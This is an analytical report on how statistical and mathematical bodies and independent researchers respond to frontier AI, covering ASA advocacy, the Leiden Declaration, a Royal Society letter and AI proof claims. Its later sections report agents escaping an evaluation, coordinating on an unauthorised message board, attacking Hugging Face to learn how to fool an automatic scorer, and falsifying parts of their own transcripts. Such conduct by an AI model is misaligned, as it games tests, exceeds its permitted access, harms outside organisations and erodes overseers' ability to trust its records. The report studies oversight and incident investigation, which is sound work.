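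In its May response, the association also asked for research on how errors spread between AI models, a problem that matters more as models work together. If five models each do one step of a task, each is right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the system succeeds only 77% of the time. The association named OpenAI and Anthropic only to say that partnerships with developers like them were essential to the nation's success.

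Speaking for themselves, the association's leaders have expressed worries about advanced AI that do not appear in its comments to the government. For a 2025 column in Amstat News, *Navigating Challenges, Embracing AI, and Shaping the Future*, the president asked colleagues about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Jeri Mulrow, who became president in 2026, replied that AI's rise was coming sooner than many expected and that neither society nor statisticians were fully prepared. The vice president, Jenny Thompson, called the conversation "scary and necessary".

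In August 2025 the association urged the Department of Education to treat statistics as part of AI literacy. The argument is reasonable, since a pupil who can't interpret an error rate can't judge an AI tool. But *ASA Response to Department of Education’s Proposed Priority and Definitions* (2025) has some careless footnotes. One attributes a passage about American government data, taken from the association's own March comment, to European Commission guidelines from 2019. The error doesn't affect the argument, but it is embarrassing because the association wants AI developers to document their sources.

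### Plans for 2026

As of July 2026, the association's list of *ASA Board Statements* contained nothing on AI after October 2024. Its *Letters Organized, Signed, and/or Sent* for 2026 include a March comment on the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to use AI in scientific research. The association wanted the programme's new research teams to include statisticians. None of the year's letters is about rules or audits for frontier developers.

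The association's board drafted a strategic plan for AI. In *Help develop the ASA's AI strategic plan by commenting on a draft*, Ron Wasserstein, the association's executive director, asked members for their views by 15 July. The plan's three priorities are education, the culture of the profession, and advocacy built around the message that nobody can develop or use AI responsibly without statistical expertise. According to *AI Strategic Plan Comments*, the form for members' replies, the board would measure success partly by the association's presence in discussions of AI governance and standards. The draft doesn't specify what the association would argue for in those discussions.

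The association has so far asked the most of its own members, who it says should be able to audit the systems they work on. It asks developers to be open but would not require it. It mainly asks the government for common benchmarks, money for research and training, and a place for statisticians in publicly funded AI projects. These requests, like the British society's recommendations, would create work for statisticians.

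### How the association decides whether to speak

When Wasserstein took his job in 2007, members often complained that no one listened to them. In *When should the ASA make a public statement on an issue?* (2017), he recalled replying, "That's because we never say anything." The association has spoken more often since then, and in 2021 its board approved a formal process for doing so.

The current version, *Process to Guide ASA’s Determination of Whether to Make a Public Statement* (2025), covers board statements and briefs to courts, but not letters or replies to government requests for comment. The executive director can approve letters and replies without the board if they agree with an earlier board decision, and otherwise consults it. The 2025 comments on AI were therefore made in the association's name but didn't have to pass the test for a board statement.

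The table applies the test to a hypothetical case in which a member proposes a statement calling on Congress to require independent audits of frontier developers. The association has not published an answer for this case, so the answers in the table are the author's own.

| The board's question | Author's answer for mandatory audits |
|---|---|
| Is the association particularly well positioned to respond? | Yes on how auditors should sample, test and report; no on whether the law should compel audits |
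| Does the issue affect the profession or the association? | Yes, because auditors would need statisticians |
| Does it affect the integrity of science or the ability to inform policy? | Yes, because officials rely on test results that outsiders often can't check |
| Is there a statistical perspective to offer, or a chance to educate? | Yes |
| Would members expect the association to be involved? | Uncertain; the board could ask them |
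| Does it involve a serious violation of professional norms? | Only if there is evidence that a developer hid or distorted results |
| Does it involve scientific freedom or human rights? | Possibly, for example if developers block outside research |

Almost any proposal about data would satisfy the second or fourth question, so the outcome depends mostly on the first, which every proposal has to satisfy. A statement about how to conduct an audit would pass easily, but one about whether Congress should require audits probably would not, unless the board defined its expertise broadly.

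The board would then have to consider the bylaw against partisan issues. If anyone doubted that the proposal was non-partisan, a majority of the voting members would have to declare it non-partisan before the usual two-thirds vote. Members who worked for an AI company might have to stand aside. If the proposal passed, 100 members could still petition for a referendum to overturn the decision.

Mandatory audits would be controversial. The White House's national AI framework of March 2026 recommended relying on existing regulators rather than creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI, according to the American Hospital Association. The American Statistical Association does not treat every disagreement with a president as partisan. In August 2025 Wasserstein called the dismissal of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics "calamitous", in a post that Amstat News later held up as an example.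 But official statistics are the association's own field, and it would find it harder to explain taking sides on AI law.

The ASA board's work on elections, a highly partisan subject, is a useful precedent. The board endorsed principles for auditing elections in 2008, risk-limiting audits in 2010 and guidance on checking vote counts in 2019. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot. The board could support this without favouring a party because it was endorsing a method. It could do the same for AI by setting out what a credible audit should contain and leaving Congress to decide whether to require one. But nobody yet has a well-defined method for checking whether a frontier model is safe, whereas statisticians had one for checking vote counts.

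Even when an issue passes the test, the board may stay silent. According to Amstat News, it also considers members' safety, the association's non-profit status and the risk to the institution. A member commenting on the process in Amstat News was concerned that federal statistical agencies would have to distance themselves from the association if people came to see it as political.

### Voluntary guidelines or compulsory evidence

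Suppose a developer advertises that its model answered 92% of test questions about medicines correctly. It doesn't mention that the test had 500 questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 94%. It also doesn't mention that the model got only 30 of the 40 questions about children right (75%), compared with 93% of the rest, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Voluntary guidelines could call for developers to publish the number of questions, the interval and the results for important groups. A committee could write them in a few months and revise them as models change, while a law might take years. Guidelines can also be more flexible. A law that listed age, sex and race would leave out kidney disease, which matters a great deal for advice about medicines. Developers, hospitals and statisticians could agree on guidelines without waiting for Congress. In this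 case, following them would take almost no work, because the developer already has the 500 answers and could calculate the missing figures in an afternoon. If the developer left those figures out through carelessness, a guideline might be enough to get them published.

The American Statistical Association also expects the market to help, since buyers will prefer tools that are fair, transparent and accountable. This could work if buyers treat missing results as a bad sign. A developer with good results for children would publish them, one with fairly good results would follow to avoid suspicion, and eventually only the worst would publish nothing. But if a hospital manager doesn't notice that the children's results are missing, the developer that publishes "75% for children" may lose the sale to a rival that publishes only "92%".

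The case for compulsion is stronger when the evidence doesn't exist yet. With only 40 questions, the interval for the children's score runs from 60% to 86%. The developer would need roughly 290 questions, written and marked by specialists in children's medicine, to narrow it to about five points either way. The developer would also have little incentive to look for harm, a problem that worries the Royal Statistical Society. If every developer had to run the test, none would lose business merely by running it. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements of how companies behave, and some developers would test thoroughly anyway because they fear lawsuits or care about the patients.

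Compulsory evidence can mislead too. If a regulator demanded separate results for 20 groups and used the usual 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%, assuming the tests were independent and the model served all the groups equally well. The regulator would have to choose the most important groups in advance or ask for stronger evidence before acting. A developer could also satisfy a badly written rule by testing its model on easy questions. Legislators would therefore need technical guidance much like the guidelines the association proposes. The association wrote only that AI should not rely "solely" on external oversight.

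Under voluntary guidelines, this developer would probably publish its confidence interval, but it would be much less likely to pay for 250 more questions about children. Leaving those questions out would hardly matter for a tool that suggests email titles, but a regulator has good reason to require them for one that advises on medicines, because the children who would suffer from a wrong answer have no say in which product the hospital buys.

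## Mathematicians: the Leiden Declaration and the letter to the Royal Society

Mathematicians began to address AI when it started to do their own work. In June 2026, sixteen researchers in and around mathematics warned governments not to believe the AI industry's claims about its products. In September, 42 mathematicians told the president of the Royal Society that AI had become so capable, and was improving so fast, that its development was an emergency.

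### How the Leiden Declaration came about

Ursula Martin of Oxford, Michael Harris of Columbia and Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden, decided to hold a workshop while in a pub during a conference in Cambridge, according to Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*. About 60 people from ten countries attended the workshop in Leiden in September 2025, including philosophers, historians and social scientists as well as mathematicians.

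Sixteen of them spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). Harris wrote on his blog, Silicon Reckoner, that the group's relations to AI were "extremely varied" and that they discussed the scope of the text at length. They published it on 2 June, once they all agreed on it. Ochigame said the process "tested everyone's patience", according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*.

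The International Mathematical Union (IMU), mathematics' world body, endorsed the Declaration in its own name, though its secretary general did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. The Isaac Newton Institute, a research centre in Cambridge, also endorsed it, according to the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026). The European Mathematical Society welcomed it as "timely and important", a weaker commitment than endorsement, and the London Mathematical Society published a neutral summary. The text had 2,616 individual signatories by 19 June and 4,443 by 24 July, according to the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page.

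### What the drafters feared and asked for

The drafters named five threats to mathematics. AI can produce arguments that look like proofs but contain hard-to-find errors, which puts pressure on reviewers. Models repeat ideas from published work without citing it. Researchers without access to the best commercial tools may lose jobs and grants to those who have it. Companies announce results in press releases before other mathematicians can judge them. Companies may also draw research towards problems that suit AI and away from those that experts consider important.

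Computers can check proofs written in a formal language, but the drafters pointed out that the difficulty then lies in translating the mathematics into that language. If someone encodes a definition wrongly, the computer may certify a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

| Addressed to | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Disclose the use of AI; take full responsibility for correctness and citations; never credit an AI system as an author; withdraw from harmful work |
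| Mathematical societies | Write rules for publishing and reviewing; protect authors who don't want AI trained on their work; help members who negotiate with companies |
| Funders | Support public laboratories that are independent of industry; consider the Declaration's values when funding joint projects with companies |
| Governments | Strengthen authors' rights; consult experts instead of relying on press releases; regulate the AI industry; pay for public computing |
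| Companies working with mathematicians | Meet the standards expected of academics; let staff speak openly about company policy |

The drafters wanted "significantly increased public oversight" of the industry, and gave military use, mass surveillance, misinformation and environmental harm as reasons. They did not propose a particular law or regulator, and did not mention human extinction. The harms they listed come mostly from how people use and sell AI, whether or not the system is a frontier model.

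The mathematician David Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objected that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. He argued that because authors usually cite only the results they use directly, human work will disappear from view as AI builds on AI, even if every citation is correct. He also asked what mathematicians should do with a proof too long for anyone to understand, such as one of 10 billion lines, which would take more than 300 years to read at a line per second. The drafters had suggested requiring human descriptions of the central arguments in automated proofs. This would work for a long proof with a clear idea behind it, but not for one that nobody can summarise.

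Timothy Gowers explained in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that he attended the workshop but did not sign the declaration, and that concrete disagreement was not the main reason. His opinions on AI are relevant because he is a Fields Medalist who has closely examined some of its results.

### The results of the summer

Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* describes how an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture shortly before the Declaration came out. The conjecture concerned how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. In a press release that the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications republished as *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Ochigame complained about closed access, missing credit and secrecy over methods. He did not dispute the result.

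In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems. One solution constructed a group, a kind of algebraic structure, that is not "sofic". Nobody had known whether such a group existed. Another concerned Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network can grow before certain patterns become unavoidable. Gowers wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see the Ramsey problem solved in his lifetime. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that he also noticed that nearly all the most celebrated results from language models were counterexamples. A counterexample refutes a general claim with a single case, and is often easier to check than to find. Gowers added that models can prove difficult statements too.

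The Navier–Stokes announcement followed on 8 September. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that they can. About 10,000 copies of an AI agent had worked on the problem for 88 hours, and translating the proof into Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step, took another 17 hours.

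OpenAI claimed to have proved two of the four statements in the official version of the Navier-Stokes problem, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Says Internal AI System Solved Longstanding Navier-Stokes Problem* (2026). Both statements allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. It is still unknown whether a fluid can break down without such a force. OpenAI's agents built on a strategy that human mathematicians had developed.

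International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that, as of 10 September, nobody had independently verified the proof and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not accepted it. Two days is too short to check a 166-page paper, so the delay was not a sign of a fault. The Lean version gives better grounds for confidence than OpenAI's word because others can run it. They still need to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one OpenAI says it has proved, which is the difficulty the Leiden drafters had pointed out.

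The September letter drew on several results, and the most famous, on Navier–Stokes, was also the newest and least checked. But the claim that models had reached the level of top mathematicians "in many parts of the subject" did not depend on that result alone. The August results impressed Gowers, who had refused to sign one declaration critical of AI in mathematics and would soon refuse another.

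### What the results mean for the profession

Many mathematicians were concerned first about mathematics itself. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Fields medallists published a separate letter, which had the support of 25 medallists and more than 7,000 signatures a week later, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The medallists argued that companies use mathematical problems to show off their models, while mathematicians solve problems mainly to understand the subject better. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb.

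Po-Ling Loh, a professor at Cambridge's Statistical Laboratory, gave a more personal account in a guest column for the magazine of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. In February she used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 to help prove a small result. The model confused two opposite kinds of curve and produced a supposed proof of the reverse of what she wanted, but it still saved her perhaps a week. She wrote that in May GPT-5.5 made it easy to produce a sophisticated paper in days, and that by July GPT-5.6 had cut this to hours or even minutes.

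Loh could imagine being content as a teacher if research disappeared from her job. She was more troubled by having no advice for her students and junior colleagues, whose careers depend on how fast and how much they publish. The number theorist Ken Ono told her that theoretical research would shrink to a small fraction of its size within three to five years, and that doctoral students should explore other fields. At a workshop in the Black Forest in late July, she found that nearly all the statisticians used AI frequently and most called themselves optimists, but none had a plan, and they expected journals or societies to produce one.

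Loh proposes a new kind of journal, which would consider a paper only if enough experts in its area had written it together. Researchers from another area would review it lightly, and only for its significance. Nobody would gain by racing to publish, and young researchers could earn strong references from the people they worked with. But if most of the experts in an area are authors, few people are left who could find their mistakes, and a newcomer who thinks the group is wrong would struggle to publish. Loh does not discuss these problems, though she says newcomers could post their work online to attract attention. That helps most when the established experts like the work.

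Loh proposes actions only for journals, universities and senior academics, and does not argue for regulating frontier AI. She writes for herself, not for the Institute.

### The letter to Paul Nurse

On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to Paul Nurse arguing that people should stop dismissing warnings of human extinction as hype, according to Times Higher Education. They said that models from OpenAI and Anthropic now matched the best human mathematicians in many parts of the subject and might well surpass them soon. They argued that the same systems were "highly likely" to be comparably strong at cybersecurity, controlling autonomous weapons, developing biological and chemical agents and spreading targeted misinformation, and to be improving as quickly in these areas.

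The signatories had in mind warnings like that of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by the end of the decade at 10%. They thought it might be too late to act by the time the danger was obvious to the public, and asked the Royal Society to "use its influence to convey this view to government and the ...".

Within about a day, the number of signatories rose from 42 to almost 200. The mathematician Ben Green had invited all mathematicians to add their names, so the later signatures show support in the profession but not necessarily among the society's fellows.

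### From theorems to weapons

The letter's argument depends heavily on the inference that AI systems that are good at mathematics will also be good at other things. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, nobody concluded that it could design a virus. The signatories can reply that the chess computer could only play chess, whereas the models that Loh used are general-purpose and people also use them to write software.

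The Leiden drafters had explained that companies are so interested in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof without human help. A developer can therefore generate huge numbers of problems, let a model attempt them and train it on the results. Companies hope that the reasoning the model learns will carry over to other subjects, which the drafters called an assumption. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, who led the drafting, told Cursor that AI was very good at applying ideas from one area of mathematics to another but much worse at developing new theories, and that its limitations were even greater outside mathematics.

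How far the skill carries over probably depends on the field. Cybersecurity resembles mathematics more closely than the others do. A company that calls its software secure is claiming that no input will make the software reveal private data. An attacker needs only one counterexample, and a computer can often check immediately whether an input works. Gowers's observation that models are especially good at finding counterexamples might reassure mathematicians who value theories, but it should worry people who run computer systems in places like hospitals.

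Cybersecurity also provides direct evidence of the danger, which doesn't have to be inferred from theorems. AISI had already seen Claude Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network. By September, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also reportedly escaped the companies' closed environments and intruded on outside websites, according to The Standard's *King Charles warns tech bosses of 'existential dangers' of AI*.

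The inference is weaker for biological weapons. Experiments with living organisms may take weeks, so a developer cannot train a model on millions of them as it can on proofs. Someone also has to do the laboratory work, and a developer can filter dangerous biology out of the training data while leaving the mathematics in. A drone has to react in a fraction of a second, so we can infer little about how well a model would control one from the success of 10,000 agents that worked for 88 hours.

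The agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, about 1,300 times the limit AISI set for each attempt at its simulated attacks. A government could pay for that many tokens, but few criminals could.

"Highly likely" is therefore a fair description of the risk in cybersecurity but overstates it in the other fields. The signatories did not need such a strong phrase. Governments build defences against floods with a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and even a moderate chance that AI could help someone make a biological weapon would justify telling ministers.

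### What mathematicians can testify to

An AI with dangerous abilities could kill everyone only if somebody used it for that purpose or it acted against its developers' wishes, and every defence then failed. Skill at proving theorems doesn't show how likely that is, so it doesn't support Coxon's 10% or any other number. The signatories' conclusion is more modest than the word "emergency" suggests, since they say only that people must not dismiss the warnings. They have good evidence against one reason for dismissing them, the claim that the companies made up the abilities to impress investors.

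Green defended the letter on the grounds that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, can see for themselves that the alarm is not just hype from companies. They can read a proof and judge how hard the problem was without trusting the company that announced it, whereas a biologist can't openly run the experiment that would settle whether a model could help make a weapon.

Mathematicians can also testify to the speed of change, though with less precision. Loh's account of February to July is vivid, but she had spent at most two hours with GPT before April, so some of the improvement she saw may have come from learning how to use it. A sudden change in one subject may also be a poor guide to change in others. Still, if AI affects mathematics first because proofs are easy to check, mathematicians may see its effects before others do, and they would be wrong to keep quiet until everyone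 else agreed.

A few days after the letter, Yoshua Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. He was speaking in New York at an event for a United Nations scientific panel that he co-chairs. He said the trouble with shouting loudly is that somebody else can shout loudly too. Another panel member, Joelle Barral, thought "investing in fear" was unhelpful, but she is an executive at Google DeepMind and has an obvious interest in calm. By Bengio's standard, the letter's first step is largely knowledge and the rest is extrapolation. The phrase "we must assume" partly reflects this, but a minister would not learn it from the word "emergency" alone.

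The Royal Society's fellows include biologists, computer scientists and engineers, who could have checked the claims about their own fields, where the mathematicians lacked expertise. In 1973, scientists worried about recombinant DNA asked their academy to look into the risks, whereas the mathematicians asked theirs to pass on a conclusion. The mathematicians had reason to hurry, since Paul Berg's committee took about a year to publish its letter and, by Loh's account, models had changed completely in less than half that time. The society could have told ministers straight away what had happened in mathematics and given a committee a few weeks to report on the other fields. It had already taken up the subject in 2023, when it joined three other academies in asking for systems to mitigate existential risk.

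### How far June and September conflict

In June the Leiden drafters told governments that companies had "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products could do. Harris accused the main laboratories of using mathematics to attract investment in "a competition to the death", according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*. Fifteen weeks later the letter's signatories said that the warnings were not hype. In headlines, the two statements could look like a reversal by the profession.

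The two texts conflict less than they seem to. The Leiden Declaration told governments to consult mathematicians instead of trusting press releases, and in September mathematicians gave their opinion. The declaration's drafters objected to companies that exaggerate their products' merits, while the letter's signatories objected to people who assume that any talk of danger is hype. One can believe that a company exaggerates how useful its model is and still fear what the model can do. The June declaration is also more explicit about regulation, since it calls for it by name, whereas the letter's request is to raise the alarm.

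The Leiden Declaration and the letter to the Royal Society contradict each other on whether mathematics measures general ability. The declaration criticises publicity that "misleadingly uses specific mathematical tasks as metrics for the general reasoning capacities" of commercial products, while the letter draws conclusions about weapons and misinformation from mathematical tasks. They cannot both be right without qualification. Mathematical skill most likely carries over well to some fields and badly to others, which would support each position only in part.

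Some of the difference comes from timing. The drafters described AI as it was in May, before the non-sofic group and Navier–Stokes results. Those results were much harder than most people had expected from AI, but they fit Portegies's description of its strengths fairly well, because they were mainly clever constructions rather than new theories. The Navier–Stokes announcement also had the faults the drafters had complained about. A company published it on its own website, used a model that nobody outside could try, and gave little explanation of why the proof works. A company can easily exaggerate how much credit its model deserves and what the result implies for other fields, but it is harder to fake a proof that anyone with the right software can check.

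### After the letter

Also in September, the International Council for Industrial and Applied Mathematics published a statement in favour of active engagement with AI that presented mathematics as a source of ways to verify AI systems and measure their uncertainty. That month, a new group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose members included Gowers and an IMU vice-president, began advising OpenAI on how to release results from an internal model. The Leiden drafters had asked professional organisations to prepare for announcements of that kind. Neither the statement nor the group's advisory work dealt with catastrophic risk.

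On 17 September, the day after the letter, King Charles III opened a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland with senior people from Nvidia, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter can't have prompted the meeting, which would have taken more than a day to arrange. The king spoke of the "existential dangers" of AI in the wrong hands. Further confidential talks followed, with help from the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, and on 4 December the king launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace.

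The ten principles are voluntary. They describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and prudence at the frontier as common sense. According to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), they also state that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly, and that humans must remain responsible when the stakes are highest. A more specific passage states that absolute limits on biological weapons, self-copying AI and attacks on critical systems would need an international agreement, and that anyone who develops dangerous abilities without safeguards should be held accountable.

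That passage covers several of the dangers that worried the mathematicians. But the foundation stressed that the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system. The companies that would have to follow them also helped to write them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation", according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads an international association for safe and ethical AI, welcomed the principles for almost the opposite reason. He thought recent cyberattacks showed that companies could not go on deciding alone, and that governments should listen to the companies' own warnings instead of offering them tax breaks and data centres.

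The Royal Academy of Engineering supported the principles through its president, John Lazar. He called them "a welcome contribution" and said engineers now had to put them into practice, according to IT-Online (2026). He said this means deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system as it changes, and being able to intervene when something goes wrong. His statement was not an adopted policy, and he did not mention an emergency. His list is more practical than the principles, but a company could do everything on it without showing the results to anyone outside.

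## Researchers outside the laboratories: what they can check and what stops them

Anyone with the right software can check one of OpenAI's formal proofs. It is much harder to check what the company's AI agents did in July 2026, when hundreds of them escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records of the attack. They learned a great deal, but only about the questions and dates OpenAI had agreed to.

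### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and the tools for building them. On 16 July it announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack had come from its own models during an evaluation. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to Tech Policy Press's *AI systems are getting more powerful*.

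OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

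About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a prototype that the company did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

OpenAI asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. On 29 July it also reached an agreement with METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour.

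### What OpenAI let the investigators see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board and, by the end, about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote out as it worked. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

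On the first two visits the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. A more detailed search by OpenAI found another three.

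Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for six out of 15 runs from about 20% to 64%, so the transcripts might have covered most of the attack or only a small part of it. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and could trace only 25% of them. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators estimated that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

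An outsider who accepted OpenAI's first set as complete would have based their account of the attack on less than half of the evidence. The investigators could discover the gap only because they also had the messages, and OpenAI could have declined to fill it. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead.

### What the investigators could and could not establish

The investigators could use the transcripts to reconstruct the order of events and read the agents' stated reasons. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying small parts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents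 wrote about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people.

The investigators found only small, obvious attempts to falsify records, but they acknowledged that skilful tampering might leave no trace. They thought it unlikely that they had missed anything ambitious, partly because they would then have expected to see some moderately serious cases too.

The investigators also could not read all the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One copy summarised a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. The investigators had no specific evidence that the model lied to them but could not rule it out. They thought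 a human with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, though no human could have read so much in six days.

The agreement with OpenAI also restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July, but the agreement covered neither activity. It also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies would work.

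A regulator would probably care most about these omitted questions. METR itself had called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's countermeasures deal with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

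Six of the seven questions in the agreement resembled ones METR had proposed. OpenAI added the other, whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators concluded that it had, because impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. The finding is useful, but OpenAI's question was also the one most likely to shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

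### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company included more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 verbatim, so they had to paraphrase others. The company also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

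The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement would be little burden to a company and would be worth having on every report of this kind. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important, but they no longer have to wonder whether the investigators privately objected to other removals.

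In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader wrote that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for allowing an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an American air crash. The board has the legal power to demand evidence from an airline, but METR and Redwood had no such power over OpenAI, so they could either accept its terms or not investigate.

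News coverage made the outside scrutiny look somewhat broader than it was. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that two independent research firms had published reports. METR and Redwood published a single report, and Greenblatt was working under contract to METR. OpenAI published its own report the same day, but the investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not vouch for it.

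### Could anyone else have found out?

In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, August 2026), Thorsten Holz argued that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but wrote that outsiders had "no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened".

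Holz's claim about discovery is too strong for the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and was the first to tell the public, though OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. The claim is stronger for incidents that no victim notices. Since the summer, OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying organisations whose systems they affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Some of those organisations may not have noticed anything. And when agents misbehave entirely inside a company, as they did on the message boards in May, outsiders have nothing to detect.

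Holz is right about reproduction. OpenAI locked the main model away, and even with the model, an outsider would have needed the company's test set-up and enough computing power to run tens of thousands of agents. His sentence is too strong on verification, because the investigators did confirm a good deal. But they could do so only because OpenAI invited them, which supports his more general complaint that the evidence is inaccessible outside the companies.

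### Four kinds of access

Outsiders can study a frontier model in roughly four ways, listed here from the shallowest to the deepest:

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Does the model give worse medical advice to people who write poor English? | What can the developer's unreleased models do? |
| Access before release | Can the model carry out a simulated cyberattack? | Will the safeguards work in the version that customers receive? |
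| Model internals | Does the model process a test differently from an ordinary request? | What did the developer's agents do last month? |
| Staff and logs | What happened in an incident, and in what order? | Would the same model have done something worse in other circumstances? |

A researcher with a public account can ask a model any questions she can pay for, but the developer receives them. The company could then train its next model on a test she spent a year writing. To avoid this problem, AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini through a technical arrangement that hid the questions from Google and the model's workings from the testers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Giving testers the model's weights would be simpler, but the experiment's thirty authors knew of no developer that had done so to protect a tester's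 questions. The arrangement still required trust, because parts of it depended on Google.

Testers with access before release see a model while the developer can still change it, but they seldom have much time. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that evaluators used to get about five weeks. Testers also often have to share one connection and are limited in how much they can use it, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). By the rule of three, a tester who wants to show that a model fails on fewer than one request in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If her share of the connection allows 500 trials a day, the test takes six days.

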